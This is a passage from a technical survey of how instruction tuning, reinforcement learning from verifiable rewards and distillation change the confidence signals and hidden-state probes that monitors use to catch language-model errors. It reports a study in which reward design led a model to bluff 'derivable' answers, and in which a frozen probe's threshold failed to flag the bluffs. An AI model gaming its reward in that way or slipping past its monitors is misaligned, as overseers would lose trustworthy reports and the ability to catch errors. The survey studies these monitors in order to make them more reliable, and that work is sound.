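Similar activations could not fully explain the transfer. For the same text, the two models' hidden states had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The base autoencoder still captured much of what was new in these states, but it used different features to do so. Only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. In a case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues identified the 64 features most specific to harmful requests in each model and found that the two sets shared only five.

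In feature drift, tuning mostly changes when existing features become active and adds few new ones. A probe is more vulnerable to these changes than an autoencoder. If one direction starts responding to different inputs, an autoencoder can still reconstruct most of the hidden state, but the probe may rely on that direction.

The risk that a direction won't survive instruction tuning depends on the layer and the token position. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. It found that autoencoders trained on the base version worked about as well on the instruct version as autoencoders trained on the instruct version itself, except at the deepest layer.

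*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared hidden states before and after post-training while models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. In three model families, the similarity between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.97 to 0.999 at the tokens of the text. At the position where the model forms its answer, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, with a median between 0.65 and 0.85 depending on the model. The measure is biased upward in samples of this size, so Laubrock puts more weight on the difference between the positions than on the values near 1. In Gemma 3, even the hidden states at the text tokens changed noticeably. The larger change at the answer position is consistent with Duan's result that probes on the response lose more AUROC than probes on the prompt.

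### Refitted truth probes usually improve

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that refitted probes improved after tuning, which suggests that tuning does not erase information about truth. They used statements built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. With a million training labels, AUROC rose from 0.889 in the base version of OLMo-3 7B to 0.904 in its instruct version, and from 0.928 to 0.938 between the 32B base and reasoning models. The gain was already present after SFT. It was larger with only 1,000 labels, where AUROC for the 7B model rose from 0.79 to between 0.84 and 0.86, depending on the training stage.

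At all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the instruct model's probe error (one minus AUROC) was 13% to 40% lower than the base model's. Ravulapalli and Chadha found a similar improvement in probes for a different property, information given in the prompt. On OLMo-2-7B, the accuracy of these probes rose from 79% to 95% at the SFT stage, then levelled off through DPO and RLVR.

These results make erasure an unlikely explanation when a frozen truth probe fails after instruction tuning. They do not show how well a frozen probe would have worked, because Wu and Wei trained a new probe for each model.

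### A true statement is not a correct answer

The truth probes above learn to classify supplied statements as true or false, while an uncertainty monitor has to detect when the model's own answer is wrong. The two tasks differ most when the model gives a wrong answer that it internally represents as true.

Suppose a model has a firm belief about the answer to each of 100 questions, 70 of these beliefs are correct, and a probe reads them all perfectly. A researcher tests the probe on 200 statements, one with the correct answer to each question and one with a random wrong answer. The probe labels as true the 70 correct answers that match the model's beliefs and labels the other 30 as false. It also labels all 100 wrong answers as false, assuming none matches a mistaken belief. Its accuracy is 170 out of 200, or 85%. When the model then answers the questions according to its beliefs, the probe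 labels all 100 answers as true and detects none of the 30 errors.

Real models are rarely certain about everything, and a monitor can use their uncertainty as a signal. But a model's own errors are usually the answers it rated most plausible, unlike false statements supplied to it, which it can often reject easily.

Many studies of truth probes use falsehoods supplied to the model. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) took many of theirs from the wrong options in multiple-choice tests or had GPT models write convincing ones. A logistic-regression probe trained on TruthfulQA correctly classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA examples but only 54% of examples from eight other datasets. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%. These results suggest that a probe's direction can depend heavily on its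 training set, even when the answers are supplied.

Laubrock shows that the correctness of a model's answers can change while probes can still read a statement's truth from its hidden states. Probes classified negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", as true or false with near-perfect accuracy in every base and post-trained model. But several base models judged these statements badly when asked, and post-training corrected their answers. This would have changed the labels for a probe of answer correctness, while a truth probe could have kept its labels.

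### Probes for the model's own errors

The closest evidence for uncertainty monitors comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. They used the same fine-tuned instruct models as in their semantic entropy tests, so the results don't cover the step from base to instruct model. For each version of a model, they fitted a logistic regression to the hidden states and used separate questions to choose the best layer. The table gives AUROC. DoRA and PiSSA are variants of LoRA.

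| Model | Question set | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | NQ-Open | 0.753 | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.744 | −2.8 |
| Mistral 7B | NQ-Open | 0.775 | 0.728 | 0.726 | 0.723 | −4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | NQ-Open | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.752 | 0.750 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.809 | 0.864 | 0.850 | 0.851 | +4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.867 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.867 | +0.1 |
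| Qwen2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.856 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.868 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SQuAD | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.779 | 0.717 | +4.5 |
| Mistral 7B | SQuAD | 0.781 | 0.745 | 0.760 | 0.759 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SQuAD | 0.736 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.746 | +0.5 |

Probes got worse on NQ-Open with every model and every adapter. On TriviaQA they improved, though barely for Mistral, and on SQuAD the result depended on the model. These results are much less consistent than those for truth probes, even though the training was lighter than full instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues refitted every probe, so the declines cannot come from reusing weights fitted before fine-tuning. They could still have several causes, since fine-tuning also changed which answers were wrong, and the remaining errors may have been harder to detect.

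The best layer sometimes moved as well. For Mistral on SQuAD, it moved from layer 13 to layers between 18 and 22, and for Llama on TriviaQA, from layer 18 to layers between 12 and 16. Some of this movement may be noise, because neighbouring layers often perform about equally well. Still, an owner who refits only at the old layer could miss a better one.

Fine-tuning also changed which monitor was best. On NQ-Open, Mistral's probe had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy before fine-tuning (0.775 against 0.705) but a lower one afterwards, averaged over the adapters (0.726 against 0.770). Llama's probe also led before fine-tuning (0.753 against 0.701) and trailed afterwards (0.724 against 0.747). The comparison is approximate because Hu and colleagues held back some questions to choose the probe's layer. An owner who chose the probe for the old model may need to revisit that choice after fine-tuning,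 even if they refit the probe.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have trained a probe on a base model's own right and wrong answers and applied it unchanged to the instruct model's answers. The closest tests of frozen probes either use a label other than correctness, such as whether a request in the XSTest benchmark is harmful, or involve a smaller update to the model, such as an adapter.

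The experiment is harder to set up than a transfer test for truth. A base model often needs worked examples in its prompt before it answers in a usable format, while an instruct model is normally prompted with a chat template, so the last token before the answer differs. The two models also get different questions wrong. A fair test would give both models the same plain prompt first and add the chat template in a separate run, as Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense did for calibration. It would also run the base model's answers through the instruct model.

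The good results for truth directions are a reason to try a base model's correctness probe on the instruct model, but until someone tests this transfer, they are not a reason to rely on the probe without measuring how well it works there.

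## What reinforcement learning for reasoning does to confidence signals

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models more accurate on problems with checkable answers, but the reward does not train them to be less confident when they are wrong. Models that reason at length also become nearly certain before they write the answer, so the answer's probability is a poor warning of error. Hidden states are a more promising signal, although few studies have followed a probe through RLVR.

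### Why the reward ignores confidence

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the wrong one a higher probability. Under next-token training on the right answer, the loss is 0.71 if the model put 51% on the wrong answer and 4.61 if it put 99% on it. Under RLVR, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 in both cases, and a right answer gets 1 regardless of the model's confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that nothing in this objective pushes down confident errors.

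In GRPO, the algorithm behind Sahoo's sycophancy experiment and much RLVR, a response with reward $r_i$ gets a score based on the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its group of sampled responses:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma}$$

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage $A_i$ and lowers the probability of the rest. If six of eight responses are right, each right one gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training keeps pushing the model towards the rewarded answer as long as groups contain both right and wrong responses. If all eight responses are wrong, every advantage is zero and the update reinforces nothing. GRPO therefore doesn't directly correct errors that the model repeats every time, and sampling monitors miss these errors too.

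Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct response. Any mixture of correct responses would earn the same reward, but the reward does favour removing all probability from wrong answers. Full confidence is harmless on problems the model has learned to solve, but not when the model is equally certain about similar problems that it gets wrong. Preference training includes a penalty that limits how far training shifts the model's probabilities, but RLVR often omits this penalty.

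### Calibration before and after training

In March 2026, Ma and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, a released chat model, with its reasoning mode switched off. They trained it with GRPO on mathematics for about 120 steps and calculated its confidence from token probabilities. The table shows results on MATH-500 and four sets of competition problems.

| Test | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
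|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7% → 90.4% | 0.075 → 0.054 | 0.743 → 0.726 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5% → 42.5% | 0.461 → 0.370 | 0.750 → 0.736 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% → 29.2% | 0.486 → 0.469 | 0.796 → 0.742 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2% → 76.1% | 0.204 → 0.160 | 0.832 → 0.850 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4% → 63.9% | 0.329 → 0.264 | 0.759 → 0.693 |
| Average of the rows | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.263 | 0.776 → 0.749 |

The study's summary reports an ECE of 0.248 after training and an AUROC of 0.796 before training, but neither figure matches its results for the separate tests.

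ECE fell on every test even though the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, because accuracy also rose and narrowed the gap between them. To separate the two effects, Ma and colleagues also report positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The reported values are larger than ECE, which is impossible under the study's formula, so the researchers probably averaged over the overconfident answers alone.

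A monitor that flagged answers below 0.9 confidence would have lost most of its alarms during this training, while anyone checking only ECE would have seen an improvement. The effect on ranking is less clear. AUROC fell on four of the five mathematics tests, but when Ma and colleagues trained the same model on programming, AUROC rose on all three code tests, by 0.02 to 0.13. Stated confidence was a weak signal throughout, and its AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance.

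### Why the final answer token is almost always certain

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) examines the single token that states the decision, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. It tests Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on commonsense questions and on judging whether prompts are safe.

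The researchers first sampled 64 responses to each question, before doing any training of their own. In 95% to nearly 100% of the responses, depending on the model and task, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. GRPO left this existing near-certainty in place because it can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and almost none of them showed uncertainty at the decision token.

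To find out where the model's near-certainty came from, the researchers took a question it had answered with a probability close to 1 and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question in the same dataset that had led to a different option. The model then chose its decision token again, with the original question still in the prompt. It switched to the option that the borrowed reasoning supported in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision again had a probability close to 1. The decision token thus mostly copies the conclusion already in the reasoning text.

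The model's uncertainty lies in which chain of reasoning it happens to write. For a question $x$, an answer $a$ and possible chains $c$, the overall probability of the answer is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, c)$$

Suppose 60% of the chains of thought a model might write conclude A and 40% conclude B, and the decision token matches the chain's conclusion with probability 0.999. The model's overall probability for A is about 0.6, but a monitor that reads the decision token's probability after a single chain gets 0.999 for whichever answer that chain reached.

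### Where a monitor should read

A monitor for a reasoning model should not rely on the probability of the final answer token. It can instead sample several complete chains and compare their conclusions. This recovers the 60/40 split in the example but takes a lot of compute when each chain runs to thousands of tokens. Resampling only the answer after one chain would repeat that chain's conclusion.

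The option that takes less compute is to probe the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe there on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and applied it to four sets of factual questions. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
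| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-Open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe also ranked answers better than stated confidence did. It worked best at about 60% to 65% of the network's depth. Its ranking transferred to mathematics problems, but its probabilities did not, so a threshold set on trivia would not carry over.

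Most of the probe's accuracy came from separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, AUROC was only 0.65. The probe can therefore help send doubtful questions to a person, but it is poor at choosing among sampled answers. Controlling for question difficulty is also essential when evaluating it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of models that pass each token through the same layers several times, found that hidden states early in the reasoning added little predictive value across questions once the baseline included difficulty. They could still help to separate two answers to the same question.

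Reading the signal earlier in the reasoning leaves more time to intervene but is less accurate. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split reasoning into stretches that each ended in an intermediate answer. In a distilled model, a probe's predictions of whether the coming answer would be right were about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a stretch, 74% near its end and 79% at best. Most of the improvement came at the start of the stretch and just before the answer. Stopping the reasoning once the probe gave an answer a high probability of being right saved up to 24% of tokens without making the model's answers less accurate.

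Probes miss some failures even at the best position. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a probe outperformed a text-only baseline but detected failures caused by a lack of ability less often than near misses.

### How a small internal change can alter confidence

RLVR changes relatively few stored weights, as the comparison with SFT showed. Mukherjee and colleagues found that more than 8,000 training steps changed only 14% of the weights even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model. They attribute this mainly to training on responses close to what the model already writes, which requires less change than learning to imitate responses from another source.

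An update that changes few weights can still affect many directions in the hidden states. The updates Mukherjee and colleagues measured had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, compared with 0.4% for a rank-16 adapter on a matrix with 4,096 rows.

Hidden states can also look almost unchanged after reinforcement learning. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (October 2026) reported a preliminary run with four checkpoints trained from base models by reinforcement learning alone. On the same prompts, the average cosine similarity between activations before and after training was at least 0.9998. The AUROC of a probe for harmful requests, trained on each base model, changed by at most 0.002.

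Two hidden states can have a cosine similarity very close to 1 and still produce very different confidence. Suppose a hidden state has length 100, and the output head's rows for two answers differ by a vector of length 2. Moving the state 1.2 units along that vector widens the gap between the two logits by 2.4, enough to raise the top answer's probability from 90% to 99%. The cosine between the old and new states is still above 0.9999.

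Tsatsos also reports that activations moved by 0.6% to 1.8% of their length, or 0.6 to 1.8 units for a state of length 100. If a probe's weight vector has length 1, a shift of one unit along it raises every score by 1. In the earlier worked example, a shift of that size increased false alarms from 5% to 26% with the threshold unchanged, but did not affect AUROC. Tsatsos did not report false-alarm rates, so the stable AUROC does not show that an old threshold would still have worked.

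An average can also hide large changes at a few positions. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt and did not read any generated reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) cites earlier work by Meng and colleagues, who found that RLVR barely changes the next-token distribution at most positions but changes it greatly at a few. If the token at one of those positions determines the model's approach to a problem, everything after it may differ. Small changes also add up over a long response. If training raises the average probability of each token from 0.99 to 0.995, the sequence probability of a 500-token response rises from 0.7% to 8.2%.

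These four checkpoints may have had only light training. Tsatsos warns against using them to draw conclusions about reinforcement learning in general, and excluded them from the main study because a model that has barely changed can't be used to test whether a probe still works after training changes the model.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) found a much larger change between Qwen3-0.6B and a public version trained with GRPO on school mathematics. In the final layer, the average cosine between old and new hidden states was 0.49. Probes separated reasoning problems from factual questions perfectly in both models, but the direction between the two class means turned by about 63 degrees on average. With equal noise in all directions, a turn of that size would lower the frozen probe's AUROC in the worked example from 0.92 to 0.74. However, Nabi did not test the old probe on the new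 model, and the two kinds of question could be told apart almost perfectly by their words alone (AUROC 0.99). Nabi also did not train the GRPO checkpoint, so the difference may include effects of other training.

### Probes before and after reinforcement learning

Bangera and Gupta followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of its RLVR stage. They planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions and trained new probes at each checkpoint to detect them. For one type of mistake, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, with no clear trend, while the model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. AUROC was just as stable for the other two types.

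Bangera and Gupta also trained a probe to tell early checkpoints from late ones. It was close to chance on the reasoning steps but reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer token, so training had changed the hidden states most where many monitors read them. Bangera and Gupta suggest that error probes from the starting model should transfer across the checkpoints, but they did not test this, since they refitted every probe. Their first checkpoint also came after 200 steps of RLVR, and the training was mild.

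In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) did apply a frozen probe. Their three-billion-weight model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. They deliberately gave a fixed reward $b$ for the answer "derivable", even without a valid proof. The answer "underivable" earned a reward $r$ only if the model also correctly listed everything that did follow. If those lists were correct with probability $p$, an honest "underivable" earned $pr$ on average, so bluffing with "derivable" earned more reward whenever $b$ exceeded $pr$.

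In ten training runs, the model ended up labeling at least 80% of the underivable problems "derivable". A linear probe trained before reinforcement learning still separated the two kinds of problem in all ten, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But at its original threshold, it misclassified 55% to 98% of the underivable problems, because their scores had moved towards those of the derivable ones. In runs where the model stayed honest or recovered, the probe was 91% to 99.6% accurate at the same threshold.

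The probe's ranking clearly held up here, but its threshold failed. A new threshold would have restored most of the probe's usefulness, and comparing its output with the model's answers would have revealed the bluffs. However, this evidence comes from one small model on an artificial task, and Ravulapalli and Chadha's frozen probe performed worse during reinforcement learning on code.

None of these studies trained a probe to predict whether a model's own answers were correct before RLVR, then tested the same probe after it. Work on finished reasoning models shows only that probes trained on those models can work. Zhang and colleagues' probes for QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had an ECE of 0.03 to 0.13 on four sets of mathematics and logic problems. *CLUE* (2025) found that hidden states separated right from wrong solutions better in two models tuned with reinforcement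 learning than in two trained by SFT or distillation. These were different models, so the training method may not explain the difference.

### Rewards that include calibration

Developers can also change the reward so that confidence matters. RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues, asks the model to state its confidence $q$ and subtracts a squared error from the usual reward. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

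$$a - (q - a)^2$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is now 0.98 at 99% confidence and 0.26 at 51%. A model that is right with probability $p$ gets the highest average reward, $p^2$, by stating a confidence of $q = p$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the reward still favours accuracy, so in theory the model can report its confidence honestly without giving up accuracy.

In practice, accuracy has often fallen. Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with GRPO, CCGSPG (which adjusts GRPO according to token probabilities) and their own method, DCPO. The table gives averages over the five mathematics tests.

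| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.26 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.37 |
| CCGSPG | Token probabilities | 57.6% | 0.23 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.14 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.13 |

RLCR was 3.9 points less accurate than ordinary GRPO, but only 0.9 points less accurate than GRPO when that model also had to state its confidence. Some of the 3.9-point gap may therefore come from requiring the model to state a confidence number. The drop was largest on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, but that test has only 30 problems. On one set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%.

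Ma and colleagues blame a conflict between improving accuracy and calibrating confidence. If a model tends to be more confident in its correct responses, reinforcing them raises its average confidence, but an overconfident model needs to lower it. Their proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. Training raises that accuracy, so the conflict may be weaker than they suggest.

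DCPO separates the goals of accuracy and calibration within each response. The model writes its reasoning and answer first, then a confidence figure. The correctness reward affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and a second reward affects only the confidence tokens. The second reward increases as the stated confidence gets closer to a target that combines the response's own correctness with the share of correct answers in its group. Without this separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.26. The researchers tested DCPO on only one model, but the results suggest that calibration can improve without reducing accuracy.

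Yaldiz and colleagues instead train the decision token directly. An added loss pushes the token's probability towards 1 if the decision is right, and pushes the options towards equal probability if it is wrong. The correctness reward no longer applies to that token. The table shows their results averaged over three model sizes and four datasets.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.1% | 0.182 |
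| SFT | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| GRPO | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| GRPO with the added loss | 86.3% | 0.085 |

The added loss lowered ECE in all 12 cases. Accuracy was slightly higher on average, although it fell by 2.7 points in the worst case. The SFT models had the lowest ECE, but they answered without reasoning first, so their decision token had no written conclusion to copy. The study does not report AUROC, so it does not show how well the retrained token's confidence distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones.

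Rewarding a model for confidence had mixed effects on calibration in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ranked a model's responses by the gap in probability between the top two token choices in the answer, then trained the model to prefer the more confident responses, without checking correctness. With a reward model and reinforcement learning, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Gemma 2 2B on school science questions fell from 0.161 to 0.051. With DPO on the same kind of preferences, it rose to 0.188.

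## What distillation passes on to the student

A distilled student learns its confidence from its teacher. How much of the teacher's uncertainty it learns depends on whether it trains on the teacher's full probabilities, single responses written by the teacher, or the teacher's scores for the student's own responses. Its hidden states depend more on the model whose weights it started from. Probes trained on that starting model can still rank the student's inputs well, although their old thresholds may no longer work.

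### Training on the teacher's full probabilities

Distillation on a teacher's probabilities uses the same next-token loss that tends to calibrate base models, but with those probabilities in place of real frequencies. If the teacher gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, the student's loss is lowest when it gives the same split. A student that learns the teacher's probabilities perfectly is therefore as well or as badly calibrated as the teacher. If the student sees only the teacher's most probable token, the target is always the first answer, and the loss keeps falling as the student's confidence in that answer approaches 100%.

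*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of target in pretraining. Its teachers, in seven sizes, predicted the next token of web text with an ECE of 0.4% to 0.6%. Students with 198 million weights were also well calibrated when they trained on the teacher's full probabilities, but overconfident when they trained on its top token. Increasing the training data from about 4 billion to 128 billion tokens improved calibration with full probabilities and worsened it with top tokens.

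The overconfident students' probabilities matched how often the students agreed with the teacher's top choice. A monitor that reads such a student's probabilities therefore estimates agreement with the teacher, which is a poor substitute for correctness wherever the teacher is unsure or wrong.

Developers sometimes store only part of the teacher's distribution to save space. In the study by Busbridge and colleagues, the full distribution took about 129 kilobytes per token. Keeping only the 128 most probable tokens raised the student's loss by 0.11 nats. Mixing in ordinary next-token training brought the loss back to within 0.01 of the original, but they did not measure how the truncation affected calibration.

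### When the teacher is overconfident

Those teachers had only been pretrained. An instruct model is usually overconfident, and its student can inherit that overconfidence. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to teach a classifier with 86 million weights to answer five-option algebra questions. They also trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the correct option from the teacher's hidden states, and used the probe's probabilities as targets for a second student.

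| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 30 |
| Student taught by the teacher's probabilities | 48% | 26.6% | 21 |
| Probe on the teacher's hidden states | 52% | 50.3% | 2 |
| Student taught by the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6 |

Brown and Russell attribute the better calibration to real uncertainty in the hidden states, which the output head distorts. The labels probably matter too, since the probe learned from correct answers with a loss that rewards calibration. The evidence is also limited to one set of questions. Neither student did much better on it than the 20% expected from guessing, and a student that guesses can be nearly calibrated and still be useless to a monitor.

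If a teacher is almost certain about everything, its full probabilities contain little more information than its top answer. *Trust the Uncertain Teacher* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that temperature scaling won't fix this, because dividing all the logits by one number cannot restore distinctions that the teacher never learned or has lost.

### Training on single responses

Most developers who distil by SFT have the teacher write one response per question. If the teacher is split 60/40 between two answers, the training example contains only one of them and doesn't record the split. A student that memorises the example will put nearly all its probability on that answer.

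Over many similar questions, though, about 60% of the sampled responses give the first answer and 40% the second. A student that cannot tell these questions apart does best by learning the 60/40 split, so sampling one response per question adds noise but no bias. Always taking the teacher's most probable response adds bias because the second answer never appears.

More responses per question reduce the noise. If the teacher gives the first answer with probability $p$, the share of $k$ responses that give it has variance

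$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}$$

The table shows the effect for the 60/40 teacher. The second column is the standard deviation of that share, and the third is the average entropy of the targets.

| Responses per question | Typical error in the target | Average entropy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Full probabilities | 0 | 0.67 |

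*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, January 2026) proves the same 1/k rate for linear regression students. For language models, it proves the weaker result that a student trained on one response per question has, on average, no more entropy than its teacher, provided that the average of many such students' distributions has no more entropy than the teacher's. This condition held for at least 99.96% of prompts when Cui and Pei measured the spread of answer embeddings instead of entropy.

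The experiments used GPT-2 as the teacher, DistilGPT2 as the student and biomedical questions. When each student learned from one sampled response per question, the students' answers were less varied than the teacher's. In a separate test, 20 students learned from the same fixed set of responses, and their answers were slightly more varied than the teacher's. Distillation therefore does not always make answers less varied. Both models are also very small by current standards.

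A sampling monitor also depends on the student varying its answers on the right questions, and even the better forms of distillation passed on little of the teacher's pattern of uncertainty here. When the student was trained on one response per question, variety in the teacher's answers explained only 7% of the differences in how much the student's answers varied. Using five responses raised this to 14%, and adding weights for the teacher's and student's consistency raised it to 15%. Training a student directly on the reference answers also gave 15%.

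Cui and Pei also trained simple classifiers on only the teacher's top label. On a dataset of forest types, a logistic regression student matched its teacher's accuracy of 72%, but its average entropy was 0.41, compared with the teacher's 0.80. This drop is real, because with 10,000 test examples the averages are accurate to within about 0.01. Cui and Pei treat it as insignificant because the one-standard-deviation ranges overlap, but those ranges describe the spread among examples, not the error in the averages. Several smaller datasets showed almost no drop.

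An entropy threshold set on that teacher would miss most of the student's mistakes. Distillation had less effect on how well entropy ranked wrong answers above correct ones. Wrong answers averaged 0.11 more entropy than correct ones in both models, but the student's entropies were more spread out, by 28% among correct answers and 54% among wrong ones. If the entropies were normally distributed, the AUROC would be about 0.66 for the teacher and 0.61 for the student.

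Students trained the same way can also differ from each other. When Cui and Pei slightly changed DistilGPT2's starting weights, the resulting students diverged noticeably. A monitor's owner should therefore treat a repeated distillation run as a new update, even if the teacher and the data are the same.

### Training on the student's own responses

In on-policy distillation, the student learns from the teacher's full probability distribution at every token of the student's own response, rather than from single answers. The usual objective, reverse KL, can still make the student overconfident when the teacher has information the student lacks.

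Take a group of questions that look alike to the student. The first answer is right for 60% of them and the second for 40%. The teacher can tell which is which and gives the right answer probability $p$ every time. The student has to use one probability $c$ for the first answer throughout. The two directions of the KL divergence lead to different values:

$$\text{forward: } c = 0.6p + 0.4(1-p), \qquad \text{reverse: } \log\frac{c}{1-c} = 0.2\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

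With $p$ at 0.999, minimizing the forward KL gives the student a confidence of 0.60, which matches its actual rate of correct answers. Minimizing the reverse KL gives 0.80. Raising $p$ to 0.999999 leaves the forward KL result at 0.60 but increases the reverse KL result to 0.94. This happens because the forward KL averages the teacher's probabilities, while the reverse KL averages their log-odds, which grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

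Measurements on language models show an effect in the same direction. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) found that the forward KL raised a student's entropy and the reverse KL lowered it, whether the student trained on its own responses or the teacher's. The change also appeared when entropy was measured on a fixed set of the teacher's responses, so part of it came from the student's weights rather than from differences in the text. The reverse KL slightly improved accuracy on mathematics and the forward KL reduced it, which gives developers a reason to choose the reverse KL even though it hides more of the student's uncertainty. Some of the forward KL's lower accuracy may come from the test, which sampled tokens at random and so penalised students with higher entropy.

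Distillation can greatly reduce the share of high-entropy tokens. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens had an entropy of at least 1.0, but only 6.8% of the student's did after training with the reverse KL. A monitor that flagged tokens at or above that level would raise about a third as many alarms on the student as on the teacher.

### Certainty from information that the student lacks

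In some recent distillation methods, the teacher is the same model as the student, but its prompt also contains a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (April 2026), Zhang, Peng and colleagues studied how this extra information affects the confidence a model states after its answer.

Suppose a model solves a kind of problem 30% of the time unaided and 90% of the time with a worked solution in the prompt. The teacher has the solution, so its confidence should be 90%. The deployed student won't have it, so its confidence should be 30%, but training moves that confidence towards the teacher's. Zhang and colleagues prove that no function of the question alone can reproduce the teacher's chance of success when the extra information matters. The best available prediction, under squared error, is the student's own chance of success. They also prove that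 if the extra information helps, the teacher's chance of success is too high a target for the student's confidence.

They tested two such methods on science questions and on tasks that require software tools. The table covers the method that puts expert demonstrations in the teacher's prompt.

| Model and task | Stated confidence, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Gap in points, before → after |
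|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7% → 97.2% | 31.0% → 49.1% | 58.7 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1% → 99.6% | 64.7% → 67.6% | 32.4 → 32.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, science | 83.1% → 88.2% | 33.8% → 45.2% | 49.3 → 43.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tools | 91.1% → 98.1% | 54.4% → 67.6% | 36.7 → 30.5 |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all four cases with distillation, and in all four with the other method, because accuracy rose more than confidence. Yet they write that distillation widened the gap. The models were badly overconfident before distillation, and most of that overconfidence remained afterward, with confidence even closer to 100%.

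Confidence that is always near 100% can't rank answers. The study measured how often a correct answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, with no credit for ties. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this fell from 0.396 to 0.085. AUROC gives half credit for ties, so the distilled model's AUROC was at most 0.54. But by the study's measure, ranking improved for Qwen3-8B on science and for Olmo 3 on tool use.

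The proposed repair changes only the target for the confidence figure. The student answers each training question several times (eight was enough in practice), and its share of correct answers replaces the teacher's near-certain figure. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this change lowered ECE from 0.321 to 0.228 and raised the ranking measure from 0.085 to 0.555. Accuracy was also slightly higher, at 70.6%. On science questions the method overcorrected, and the model's confidence averaged 12 points below its accuracy.

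These results concern stated confidence. They don't show what happened to the answers' token probabilities or to the hidden states, so a monitor that reads either of those needs to be tested separately.

### Base-model probes on distilled models

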